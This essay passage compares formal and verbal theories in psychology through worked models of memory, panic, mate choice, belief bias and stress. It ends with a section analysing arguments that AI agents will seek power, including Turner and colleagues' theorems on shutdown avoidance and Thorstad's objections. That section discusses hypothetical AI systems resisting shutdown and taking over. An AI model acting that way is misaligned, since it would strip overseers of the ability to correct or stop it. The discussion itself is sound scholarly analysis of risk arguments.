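Oude Maatman agrees that formal models can reduce contrastive underdetermination, since few theories predict the same precise number. But a verbal theory can also make a risky prediction. Suppose it predicts the direction of an effect in five different situations. If the five are independent, guessing would get them all right only about 3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a false theory would pass the test above that required a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. He also mentions the structure of DNA, where the prediction was about the form of a molecule, not the size of an effect.

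His main objection concerns holistic underdetermination, which a precise prediction can make worse. Suppose that the true correlation between two traits is 0.55, as a theory predicts, but that each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20 per cent of the variation in its scores is random error. The correlation between the scores will be about

0.55 × √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.44.

A true theory that predicted a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6 would fail in a large sample, while a vague prediction that the correlation is positive would succeed. Meehl himself had said that physicists depend on accurate instruments as well as rich mathematics, like "an invisible hand wielding fine calipers". Robinaugh and colleagues took their title from this remark. Formal theory, however, supplies only the mathematics and not the instruments.

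Robinaugh and colleagues reply, as Oude Maatman reports, that psychologists should formalize their theories of measurement too. This works in the example, because a model that included the questionnaires' random error would predict 0.44. It works less well if a questionnaire measures the wrong thing. A test of anxiety might in fact measure people's willingness to admit to anxiety. A psychologist can write an equation for either, but the equation does not show which one the test measures. Oude Maatman accepts that formalizing exposes assumptions about measurement, but says that somebody must then find out whether they are true.

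Another dispute is about whether modelling makes people think more carefully. Oberauer and Lewandowsky argue that anyone who formalizes a theory has to state its boundary conditions and the other variables that matter. Oude Maatman replies that this gets the order wrong, because a modeller needs a specific theory to begin with. He writes that if the aim is careful thought, psychologists could pursue it directly, for instance by analysing their concepts or reading philosophy.

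The examples from biology count against part of this reply. Hamilton thought carefully about altruism and noticed that relatives compete, but it took a model to show that this competition can exactly cancel the benefit of altruism. Oude Maatman allows for such cases and calls formal modelling extremely useful where a theory is too complex to reason through unaided. His point is stronger for assumptions that never enter the equations. A researcher who rewards participants with chocolate assumes that they all like chocolate, and a model of learning from rewards will not reveal this assumption.

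He adds that formal modelling has assumptions of its own. Models that predict quantities assume that the variables can have numerical values, which some critics doubt for many psychological variables. He also fears that if modelling became standard in a field, researchers would come to prefer simple theories and tightly controlled experiments, because modelling works best on simple systems.

### Precise equations for an unclear concept

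The word "stress" has several meanings. Oude Maatman points out that psychologists may use it for a state of the body, a feeling or a combination of the two. Suppose that a psychologist proposes that stress halves every hour after an exam:

S(t + 1) = S(t) / 2

The equation makes exact predictions. To test it, the psychologist measures the hormone cortisol in students' saliva and asks how stressed they feel. The table shows invented results, converted to a scale on which every measure starts at 8.

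| Hours after the exam | Equation | Cortisol | Reported stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The equation is perfect if stress is a state of the body that cortisol measures directly. If stress is a feeling, the equation is wrong, and cortisol is at best an indirect measure. The definition also affects how to design experiments. Injecting cortisol is a clean way to cause stress under the first definition, but it may not be under the second, because the person's other mental states could interfere. The equation doesn't indicate which definition is right, and a simulation would give the same curve for both.

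Eronen and Romeijn (2020), in *Philosophy of science and the formalization of psychological theory*, find a similar difficulty in physics. Physicists can test whether light travels in straight lines through space only after they have said how they will identify a straight line by measurement. Newton could write his laws of motion because he had replaced Aristotle's idea that things have natural places with concepts such as mass and force, and because earlier scientists had carefully defined velocity and acceleration. Eronen and Romeijn think that forming such concepts was more than half of the scientific work.

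Psychologists can still use mathematics before they have finished defining a concept. Eronen and Romeijn describe a process in which scientists begin with a rough concept and a rough measure and use each to improve the other. Their example, taken from the philosopher Hasok Chang, is temperature. They think mathematics helps because it makes the adjustments precise and visible. They also warn against fixing a definition too early. A psychologist who defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure cannot ask whether the tests could be better.

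Grahek and colleagues would combine modelling with construct validation, a method that Meehl helped develop in the 1950s. Researchers using it check whether a test measures what it should by testing a network of predictions. For example, a good measure of depression should have a strong positive correlation with neuroticism and a strong negative one with extraversion. If the correlations are absent, the fault may lie in the measure, the concept or the predictions, and researchers revise them and test again. In the stress example, they would look at what else the hormone and the reported feeling predict before judging the equation.

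Construct validation alone leaves the mechanism vague and modelling alone leaves the measures in doubt, so combining them is sensible, though slow. Grahek and colleagues observe that psychologists cite the founding paper on construct validation very often but commonly misunderstand the method, for example by treating one good statistic about a questionnaire as proof that the questionnaire is valid.

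### Robust phenomena and causes

*The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) gives three reasons why good psychological theories are so hard to develop. One is unclear constructs. Another is that psychology has relatively few robust phenomena, which are patterns reliable enough to rule theories out. The third is that psychologists have trouble discovering what causes what.

Advocates of formal theory agree that psychologists need robust phenomena to theorize about. Borsboom and colleagues begin their procedure with such phenomena and warn against theorizing about effects that may not exist, such as extrasensory perception. They also think psychology has some robust phenomena. For example, people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and major depression often occurs together with generalized anxiety disorder. The disagreement is about how many such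 patterns there are. A psychologist who thinks there are few will want to spend more time on observation and description. If there are a reasonable number, psychologists' time is better spent explaining them.

Even a robust pattern may leave its causes uncertain, as it does with the three symptoms. With equations for both theories, a psychologist can see that treating insomnia would be a useful test. But a treatment for insomnia may also reduce rumination directly or relieve the depression that is the supposed common cause. Fatigue could then decrease whichever theory is right, so the psychologist still has to find a treatment that directly affects only sleep.

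### Theories in name only

Daniel Nettle, whose criticism of claims about living fast and dying young came up in the debate over ageing, accepts in a blog post that formalizing a theory has benefits. But he argues that many so-called theories in psychology are loose frameworks, and suggests that psychologists could instead stop calling them theories. Researchers can describe a phenomenon well, or find out which things occur together, and test particular hypotheses along the way, without a theory.

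Nettle blames journals for some of the confusion, because psychologists have felt obliged to start a paper with a theory in order to publish it. He names eleven examples, among them terror management theory and social identity theory, and says that none is ready to be turned into a computational model. Formalizing them too soon could entrench a bad definition for years. He adds that Smaldino, one of the strongest advocates of models, wrote an article with Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan that makes a somewhat similar argument.

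Borsboom and colleagues would probably agree that a framework is not yet a theory, since they call an early verbal version a "prototheory". But they would be less willing to do without theories. In their view, psychologists who lack them keep rediscovering the same ideas, cannot tell which treatments are likely to work best and often do not know what to study next. These problems are real, but calling a framework a theory doesn't reduce them. Nettle's advice therefore seems compatible with theirs, as long as somebody eventually tries to explain what the descriptive work has found.

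Published research gives some support to the idea that theories play a smaller part in psychology than psychologists assume. *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)* (McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,225 articles from a leading journal that requires theoretical significance. Only 24 per cent named a specific theory, and about 11 per cent claimed to test a prediction from a theory. The study's best-known figure for such claims, 15 per cent, is a share of the 1,605 articles that used the word "theory" or "theories". Both figures for these claims are approximate, because the coders often disagreed at first about whether an article made one.

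The articles mentioned 359 theories, most of which appeared in only one article, which fits Mischel's joke about toothbrushes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish a signal from noise, appeared most often, 27 times in 11 years.

There seems to be no published count of how often psychologists now propose formal theories, and McPhetres and colleagues did not count them. The nearest figure in their study is that 5 per cent of the 1,605 articles, or about 85, relied mainly on something other than self-reports, observed behaviour or measurements of the body. That group includes articles that presented new methods as well as those that used computational modelling, and some articles in the other groups may also have contained a model. The survey ends in 2019, before most of the calls for formal theory, so it cannot show whether those calls have changed what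 psychologists publish.

### Is the lack of formal models what holds psychology back?

Nobody in this debate denies that models expose assumptions and show what follows from them. Oude Maatman, the harshest critic, would add modeling to any psychologist's methods, and Borsboom and colleagues would not ask anyone to model a phenomenon that may not exist. They disagree about what psychologists should do first, which matters because time and money are limited.

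Those who want models first can point out that psychologists have long relied on verbal theories, and that Robinaugh and colleagues found little improvement more than forty years after Meehl's complaint. But psychologists have also had construct validation since the 1950s and, according to Grahek and colleagues, have often done it badly. Neither record shows that the other approach would have worked better.

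Comparing fields within psychology can't settle whether formal models strengthen theories either. Fried describes psychological theories as generally weak, except in cognitive and mathematical psychology, which both rely heavily on models. But these fields also study things that are unusually easy to measure, such as how quickly and accurately people respond to a signal. Their theories may be strong because of the models, or good measurements may have made the models possible. Evolutionary biologists had a similar advantage in the cases where modelling worked best, because they mostly agreed on what counted as a birth, a death or a copy of a gene. A better test would be a theory that psychologists formalized while they still disagreed about its main concepts.

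## Psychological theories that were formalized, and what came of it

When biologists formalized the arguments about altruism and ageing, they found that some conclusions did not follow. Psychologists who formalize a verbal theory more often find that it fits many models, which make different predictions.

### How choices multiply in a theory of working memory

In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory, which holds information for immediate use, has several components. One of them, the phonological loop, holds speech sounds that fade within about two seconds unless the person rehearses them, for example by silently repeating a telephone number until they can dial it. Long words take longer to rehearse, so the theory explains why people remember fewer long words than short ones.

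In a 2010 textbook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Simon Farrell used the phonological loop to show how many models can fit one verbal description. The table is a simple example of how the choices multiply.

| Question for the modeller | Possible answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How does a sound fade? | All at once, by a steady amount or by a steady proportion | 3 |
| What does rehearsal do? | Restores the sound fully or strengthens it a little | 2 |
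| Which word comes next in rehearsal? | The next on the list or the weakest | 2 |
| Do sounds go on fading during recall? | Yes or no | 2 |
| How does the person remember the order? | By links between neighbours, by position or by making earlier words stronger | 3 |

These answers can combine in 72 ways (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), and each further yes-or-no question doubles the number.

Suppose the memory of a word's sound vanishes all at once after two seconds, unless the person rehearses the word, which restores the memory fully. Suppose also that the person rehearses the words in list order, taking a quarter of a second for a short word and half a second for a long one. If nothing fades during recall, the person can remember eight short words or four long ones, because they must get back to each word within two seconds.

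If sounds keep fading during recall, and saying a word aloud takes twice as long as rehearsing it, the last word on a list of n words must stay in memory for 2n − 1 times as long as it takes to rehearse one word. The person can then recall only four short words or two long ones. But if sounds last four seconds instead of two, the person can again recall eight short words or four long ones. Both models also predict that long words are harder, so psychologists can't use that finding or the number of words people remember to choose between them. They would need a separate measurement of how long sounds last. Psychologists still dispute whether sounds in memory fade with time at all, or whether other material interferes with them.

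### Panic attacks as a vicious circle

A panic attack is a sudden surge of fear and bodily arousal that can seem to come from nowhere. In 1986 David Clark explained it as a vicious circle. Someone notices a racing heart, takes it as a sign of danger, such as a heart attack, and becomes frightened, which makes the heart race faster.

Clark's theory does not specify how much threat a given level of arousal produces, or vice versa, so Robinaugh and colleagues turned it into four sets of equations. Each effect was either a straight line or an S-shaped curve, which is flat at low levels, steep in the middle and flat again at high levels. They then raised arousal to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is very high, and simulated what followed. With two straight lines, arousal and threat stayed at a moderate level. A surge that then subsided occurred only when threat raised arousal along a straight line and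 arousal raised threat along an S-curve.

One success in four attempts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the modellers tried only one set of numerical values for each curve, and they chose one value because earlier work had associated it with panic. A gentle S-curve is almost a straight line, so with other values the version with two S-curves should behave much like the successful one.

Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Waldorp (2019), in *Advancing the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, had already built a much larger model around the successful version. Cui, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology*, isolate its three core equations. With the default values, the changes per minute are:

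- change in A = 0.5 × (T − A − H)
- change in T = 1/(1 + e^(−k(A − h))) − T
- change in H = 0.05 × [1/(1 + e^(−20(A − 0.4))) − 0.5H]

A is arousal, T is perceived threat, and H is homeostatic feedback, the body's tendency to calm itself after strong arousal. The steepness (k) and midpoint (h) of the S-curve depend on how strongly the person believes that arousal is a sign of danger.

For a person whose belief is at the midpoint of the scale, k is about 17 and h is 0.5. If H is zero and arousal is 0.4, threat moves toward about 0.16, which is too low to sustain the arousal, and both die away. If arousal is 0.6, threat moves toward about 0.84 and raises arousal further. A small difference in initial arousal therefore determines whether the person panics. For a person with no such belief, k is 10 and h is 1. Even an arousal of 1 then produces a threat of only 0.5, so the feedback between arousal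 and threat cannot sustain an attack.

Feedback then ends the attack. While arousal stays high, H climbs from zero and passes 0.28 after about six minutes. Cui and colleagues found that above this level the equations for arousal and threat have only one resting state, which is calm. They conclude that panic requires both a strong enough belief that arousal is dangerous and moderate feedback. Clark's circle explains the surge, but the end of the attack depends on feedback that the modellers added to make the simulation behave as expected.

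### What the larger panic model explained

Other parts of the model describe how people learn from an attack. *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, a supplement to the published model, gives the rules. If a person tries to escape on a day with strong fear, for instance by leaving a shop, their belief that arousal is dangerous moves a quarter of the way towards the greatest threat they felt that day. If they don't try to escape, the belief falls by a tenth. For example, if the belief starts at 0.5 and threat reaches 1 on each of five days, the belief rises to about 0.88 with escape and falls to about 0.30 without it. Escape also reduces threat at the time, so the person gets relief now but more panic later.

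Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Waldorp reported that the model could explain why some people are more prone to panic than others, the main features of attacks, the onset of panic disorder and the benefit of cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because therapists often ask patients to experience arousal without escaping, and the learning rule already includes the assumption that this weakens the belief. The model does show that the rule is strong enough to affect later attacks, which is less obvious.

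The journal version, *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (2024), tested the model on five phenomena. It reports that the theory can explain the core ones, but that formalizing it revealed shortcomings in theories of panic and gaps in the evidence. One basic gap was the shape of the effects that arousal and threat have on each other. Robinaugh and colleagues found little research on this, although psychologists had published thousands of articles on panic disorder since Clark's paper. They chose the S-curve because they believed that people can have small fluctuations in arousal without feeling threatened.

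Measurement is another difficulty. Suppose a person feels no threat for 50 minutes and a threat of 0.9 for the next ten, and a questionnaire then asks how threatened they felt during the hour. The average is 0.15 and the peak is 0.9. Robinaugh and colleagues point out that a person might report either, or give more weight to the last few minutes. Predicting questionnaire data from the model therefore requires an assumption about how people answer, and if the predictions don't match the data, the theory or that assumption could be wrong.

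### Why partners resemble each other

The same researchers came closer to refuting a theory when they simulated how people choose partners. Romantic partners tend to be similar in attractiveness, intelligence and other traits. One theory is that people look for a partner at their own level. Another is that everyone wants the most attractive partner available, so the most desirable people pair off with each other.

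To simulate the second theory, a modeller has to define attraction. Suppose a person's ideal partner scores 7 for kindness and 7 for intelligence, and anything from 5 to 9 is acceptable. One candidate scores 5 and 5, another 7 and 4.5. The first is more attractive if attraction means the number of acceptable traits (two against one), but the second is more attractive if it means closeness to the ideal (a distance of 2.5 against about 2.8). Daniel Conroy-Beam and colleagues programmed both definitions in 2019. In Robinaugh and colleagues' simulations, partners resembled each other under the distance definition but not under the counting definition. Someone who says only that people choose the most attractive partner has therefore not predicted whether partners will resemble each other.

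Robinaugh and colleagues then used the distance rule to compare the two theories. "Mate value" is how attractive a person is to the opposite sex in general.

| | Average correlation between partners' mate values |
|---|---|
| Data from 45 countries | 0.38 |
| People seek the most attractive partner | 0.45 |
| People seek a partner at their own level | 0.64 |

A significance test for a positive correlation would have supported both theories. The result in the second row is closer to the data, and the simulation that produced it also reproduced three other findings: people mostly get the traits they want in a partner, people with high mate value get more of those traits, and people with high mate value have higher standards. The simulation in which people sought partners with mate value similar to their own reproduced none of the three.

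Robinaugh and colleagues trace part of the failure to an assumption in both simulations that children inherit traits and preferences, and that parents with certain traits have more children. Under this assumption, if people do not choose the most attractive partner they can get, preferences never settle on the traits that increase reproduction, and some of the expected patterns do not appear. A supporter of the failed theory could reject this assumption instead of the theory. The researchers also warn against drawing conclusions about real couples from the simulations, which they meant as an illustration.

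### Belief bias and the hidden model in a subtraction

The argument "All dogs are animals, some animals bark, so some dogs bark" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, because the barking animals could all be seals. People often accept such arguments. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this tendency, called belief bias, by asking people to judge valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

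People are more likely to accept a conclusion if they find it believable, whether or not the argument for it is valid. In many experiments, they also seemed worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. Several theories offered explanations, such as that people examine a conclusion more carefully when they find it hard to believe.

Researchers usually measured accuracy by subtracting the share of invalid arguments that people accepted from the share of valid arguments they accepted. In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this subtraction relies on an unstated model of how people answer, and that the model was wrong.

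Their alternative was signal detection theory. Suppose each argument feels more or less convincing, and people accept it if the feeling exceeds a threshold. The feelings form a bell curve for invalid arguments and another for valid ones, with an average one standard deviation higher. Suppose also that people set the threshold half a standard deviation below the average for invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and half a standard deviation above it when the conclusion is unbelievable. They then accept the following shares of each kind of argument.

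| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Unbelievable | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

The two bell curves are the same distance apart in both rows. Only the threshold has moved, which psychologists call a change in response bias. That shift alone makes it look, after the subtraction, as if people reason much better about unbelievable conclusions.

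The subtraction would measure accuracy correctly if people either detected whether an argument was valid or guessed. Suppose they detect the answer 30 per cent of the time. If they guess "valid" in 90 per cent of the other cases, they accept 93 per cent of valid arguments and 63 per cent of invalid ones. If they guess "valid" in only 40 per cent, they accept 58 and 28 per cent. The difference is 30 points both times, so it does not depend on how often they guess "valid". Anyone who uses the subtraction to measure accuracy is therefore assuming something like this account of how people answer, even if they have never written it down.

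The two models predict different shapes for a plot of how often people accept valid arguments against how often they accept invalid ones, as they become more willing to accept arguments in general. The model of detecting and guessing predicts a straight line, and signal detection predicts a curve. Dube and colleagues drew the plot using people's ratings of their confidence in each judgment. It was curved, and a model in which belief affected only response bias fitted the data well. This suggested that the theories about careful reasoning had been explaining a change in accuracy that had not occurred.

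Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that confidence ratings can produce a curve even if people always either detect the answer or guess. Suppose, for example, that people detect the answer 40 per cent of the time but say they are sure in only 70 per cent of those cases. When they guess, they choose "sure valid" and "sure invalid" 20 per cent of the time each, and "unsure valid" and "unsure invalid" 30 per cent each.

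| Answers counted as accepting | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "sure valid" | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
| Both "valid" answers | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| All except "sure invalid" | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

On a straight line, the difference would have been 40 points throughout. The curve comes entirely from how people use the rating scale. Klauer and Kellen's objection therefore weakened the evidence from the shape of the plot, but it did not show that simple subtraction was a safe measure after all. Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion later that year.

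In 2018 Dries Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people. They found that belief does not change accuracy in general but can do so depending on other factors, such as differences between individuals. This supports much of what Dube and colleagues claimed, though not the stronger claim that belief never affects how well people reason. Trippas and colleagues also concluded that researchers could reanalyse older experiments that lacked confidence ratings if they used suitable statistical models instead of the subtraction.

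### Stress as a machine with states

Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's 1984 book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* describes stress as a relationship between a person and their surroundings. People feel stress when they judge that a situation strains or exceeds their resources and endangers their well-being. In primary appraisal, they judge whether the situation is stressful, harmless or irrelevant. In secondary appraisal, they consider what they could do about it. They then cope by changing the situation or how they feel about it.

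Finkel, Fougea and Le Roux (2025), in *An Automata-Based Method to Formalize Psychological Theories*, translated this theory into automata. An automaton is a machine with a set of states and permitted moves between them, like a turnstile that can be locked or unlocked. They began with a one-state automaton, then added or refined one part of the theory at a time. The final version has five automata running in parallel, for appraisal, the calculation of stress, the environment, coping, and the person's commitments (what matters to them). Some moves must happen in several automata at once. For example, a person cannot appraise a situation as stressful while the first automaton is in the sleep state.

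In one possible run, a person wakes up, looks at their situation and finds it stressful. They consider a way of coping and reject it. They find the situation stressful again, consider another way of coping and judge it good. They use it, the situation changes, and they no longer find it stressful.

The translation forced several decisions about matters that the verbal theory leaves open or describes loosely.

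| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Do people appraise situations while asleep? | No, only while awake |
| Does the model include action without stress? | No, coping only follows an appraisal of stress |
| How are the two kinds of appraisal connected? | They are separate states that the person can move between repeatedly |
| How does a person choose a way of coping? | They use one as soon as they judge it good |

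Finkel and colleagues could not find the last mechanism in the book, so they chose a simple rule and note that any theory of decision-making could replace it. The third decision is also debatable, because Lazarus and Folkman wrote that the two appraisals cannot be considered separate. In the automaton, a person can go back and forth between them but never make both at once.

A formalization can add claims of its own. In one worked example, a man wants at least 1,000 euros in his account, but thieves sometimes empty it. He copes by saving or by telling himself that money is not so important. In the model, saving may bring the balance back above 1,000 euros, and telling himself this may end his commitment to having that much. Once that happens, he can never again care about having 1,000 euros, because no move in the model restores the commitment. The verbal description doesn't imply this, and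 Finkel and colleagues probably did not intend it as a claim about people.

The model also rules out very little. Finkel and colleagues say that the man is stressed exactly when his balance falls short of what he cares about, but they leave it to later work to connect this rule to the automaton that calculates stress. For now, each appraisal can come out either way, whatever his balance, so observing a rich man under stress and a poor man at ease would not be evidence for or against the model. The model contains no probabilities or durations, and the paper does not test it against data.

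Finkel and colleagues argue that their method will let computers check a theory's properties and compare it with rival theories. Both hopes are reasonable, since engineers have long used automata in this way, but the paper leaves them for future research. So far, its main result is a list of decisions that anyone building a more ambitious model of stress would also have to make.

### Would independent modellers agree?

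If a verbal theory leaves so much open, two teams who formalize it separately may produce different models. There seems to be no published experiment in which several teams, or several language models, independently formalized the same psychological theory and then compared the resulting predictions. In each case above, a single team wrote all the alternatives, so we know that different models are possible but not how often people would choose them.

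The closest comparison is another model of panic. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* formalizes a clinical account of one patient, who feared a heart attack when her heart raced in the cinema. It uses ecologists' equations for predators and prey, with panic as the prey and avoidance as the predator. More panic therefore leads to more avoidance, which then reduces panic. Avoidance becomes more likely if the patient finds that it brings relief.

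In Robinaugh and colleagues' model, avoidance instead depends on the belief that arousal is dangerous, and it reduces both fluctuations in arousal and the chance of entering a situation that makes arousal seem more threatening. Avoidance can reduce panic in both models, but a therapist would have different quantities to measure in each. But the comparison cannot show that modellers disagree about the same theory, because one team modelled a patient and the other a disorder.

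A proper experiment would give every team the same text and ask for predictions about situations the text does not mention. Even then, two teams might agree out of habit rather than because the theory requires it, since psychologists who build models of this kind often use the same S-shaped curve. A language model might also repeat a published formalization from its training data. Testing an obscure or newly written theory would make that less likely.

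### Why ambiguity was more common than refutation

Researchers who formalized theories of working memory, panic, mate choice and stress found ambiguities in them. The work on belief bias came closest to overturning a conclusion, but it challenged how researchers had measured accuracy, not a derivation within one of their theories. In the biological cases with the clearest outcomes, everyone had to accept certain rules, such as that each offspring has one mother and one father. Psychologists rarely have such rules, so if one version of Clark's circle fails to produce panic, his supporters can adopt another that his account also allows.

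However, they have to defend something more specific. A supporter of the successful panic model has to claim that threat stays low when arousal rises a little, then climbs steeply as arousal rises further. Psychologists could test this by raising people's heart rates by different amounts, with exercise or caffeine for example, and asking each time how threatened they feel. If threat rose in a straight line from the start, that would count against the panic model but not against Clark's verbal theory.

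## Power-seeking in AI: an informal argument and its theorems

One of the most prominent arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic was also first made in words. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, and in 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. According to the thesis, a few instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

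Later writers often summed the list up as power. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, as Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals are the ones people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy.
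4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in ways that have large effects.
5. This will continue until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If power serves nearly any goal, misaligned agents have a reason to seek it, and people will struggle to find a useful goal for which power would be worthless.

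### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad finds an inference inside Bostrom's thesis, and a further claim that the argument needs but the thesis does not contain. He separates three claims:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

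Someone can accept the claim about usefulness and reject the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Also, far fewer people want to rule the world than want to earn a salary.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent can have reasons other than scruples not to pursue something useful. Being a billionaire might help him, but he does not try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources and technology so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's desires.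 Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

### How the theorem works

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle by proof whether the worry that AI will seek power merely projects human instincts onto machines. They used the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward.

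The theorems are about Markov decision processes. Such a process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent adds up the rewards of the states it visits, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step before it is received. If γ is 0.9, staying forever in a state with a reward of 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total.

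Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal and average over many of them:

power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total the agent can expect when it starts from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer control it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

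Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down can only stay where it is, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two rooms, and stay in either, can settle in the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. With nine rooms, its power is 9/10.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and permute it, shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. They say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting values, at least as many shuffles favour the first option as favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, not counting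 shuffles that favour neither option.

Suppose a patient agent, one that cares only about its average reward in the long run, has to choose where to stay for good. It can shut down or settle in one of four rooms. The rewards for these five options are 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order. Of the 120 ways to assign them, 24 give shutdown the 5. In the other 96, the agent does better in one of the rooms, so it avoids shutdown in 4 cases out of 5. The same fraction holds for any five rewards with a single highest value.

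This holds only if the agent is patient. Suppose the agent has to go through a corridor to reach the rooms and cares only about the next step. It then compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor, and shutdown has the higher reward half the time.

The agent also avoids settling in any particular room 4 times out of 5, so the count is not specific to shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that a robot that maximizes its average reward will tend not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room, but may well pass through it. Shutdown differs because the agent cannot leave, so if its best state is elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown altogether. They conclude that in the video game Pac-Man, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

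### Why the theorem is not a tautology

Agents that want to achieve goals will not necessarily seek power, even if power is defined as the ability to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix. The following example gives the same numbers. Three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row, and an agent can enter at A or B. It can then stay where it is or move on to the next room, but it can never go back.

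| Entrance | Rooms within reach | Power | Share of cases in which it is the best entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B and C | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| B | B and C | 2/3 | 2/3 |

From A, the agent can reach all three rooms, so A gives it more power. But a patient agent should enter at A only if A itself has the highest reward, because otherwise it reaches the highest-reward room sooner through B.

The definition of power also assumes that the agent can find the best plan. In theory, anyone can choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the plans an agent can find. On this definition, a limited agent may have more power in a place with two options it knows about than in one with three options, two of which it would never discover.

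The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and his coauthors conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

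Some readers have given such theorems more weight. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found the evidence for catastrophic power-seeking inconclusive, but counted "formal proofs" among the reasons to expect that some AI systems will seek power. How much the proofs add depends on which of Thorstad's three claims they support.

### Dreamland

In his simplest objection, Thorstad replaces the environment's shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave and can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep.

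If Dreamland has 12 states and the four rooms are still available, the agent can settle in 16 places. When we shuffle 16 different rewards among them, the highest falls in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 16. The agent avoided shutdown 80 per cent of the time, but it now enters an equally harmless region 75 per cent of the time. It would do so more often if Dreamland were larger.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and would value all 12 states about equally. If it valued them exactly equally, Dreamland would get a single draw, like each of the rooms, and the agent would choose it only one time in five. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it means abandoning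 the method of counting states. If an agent may regard 12 states as one, it may also regard the four rooms as one, and then it avoids shutdown only half the time.

The problem is that the result depends entirely on how the modeller divides the world into states. Every such model needs some division, so the choice looks logistical, and a modeller may not expect it to matter. Similarly, an assumption made for convenience nearly determined the result of Maynard Smith's haystack model.

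The Dreamland example is a weaker objection to the verbal argument. A robot cannot fetch coffee while in Dreamland or when it is dead, so if fetching coffee is its only goal, it has a reason to avoid both, regardless of how many states each contains. Counting states therefore leaves out part of what made the verbal argument persuasive, namely that many goals concern the world outside the agent.

### Shutdown is not takeover

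Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe depends on the premise that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the theorem is about whether agents will avoid shutdown. In Carlsmith's argument, shutdown matters later, when someone objects that people could switch off an AI system that was trying to take over. Resistance to shutdown would answer that objection, but it would not explain why the system was trying to take over.

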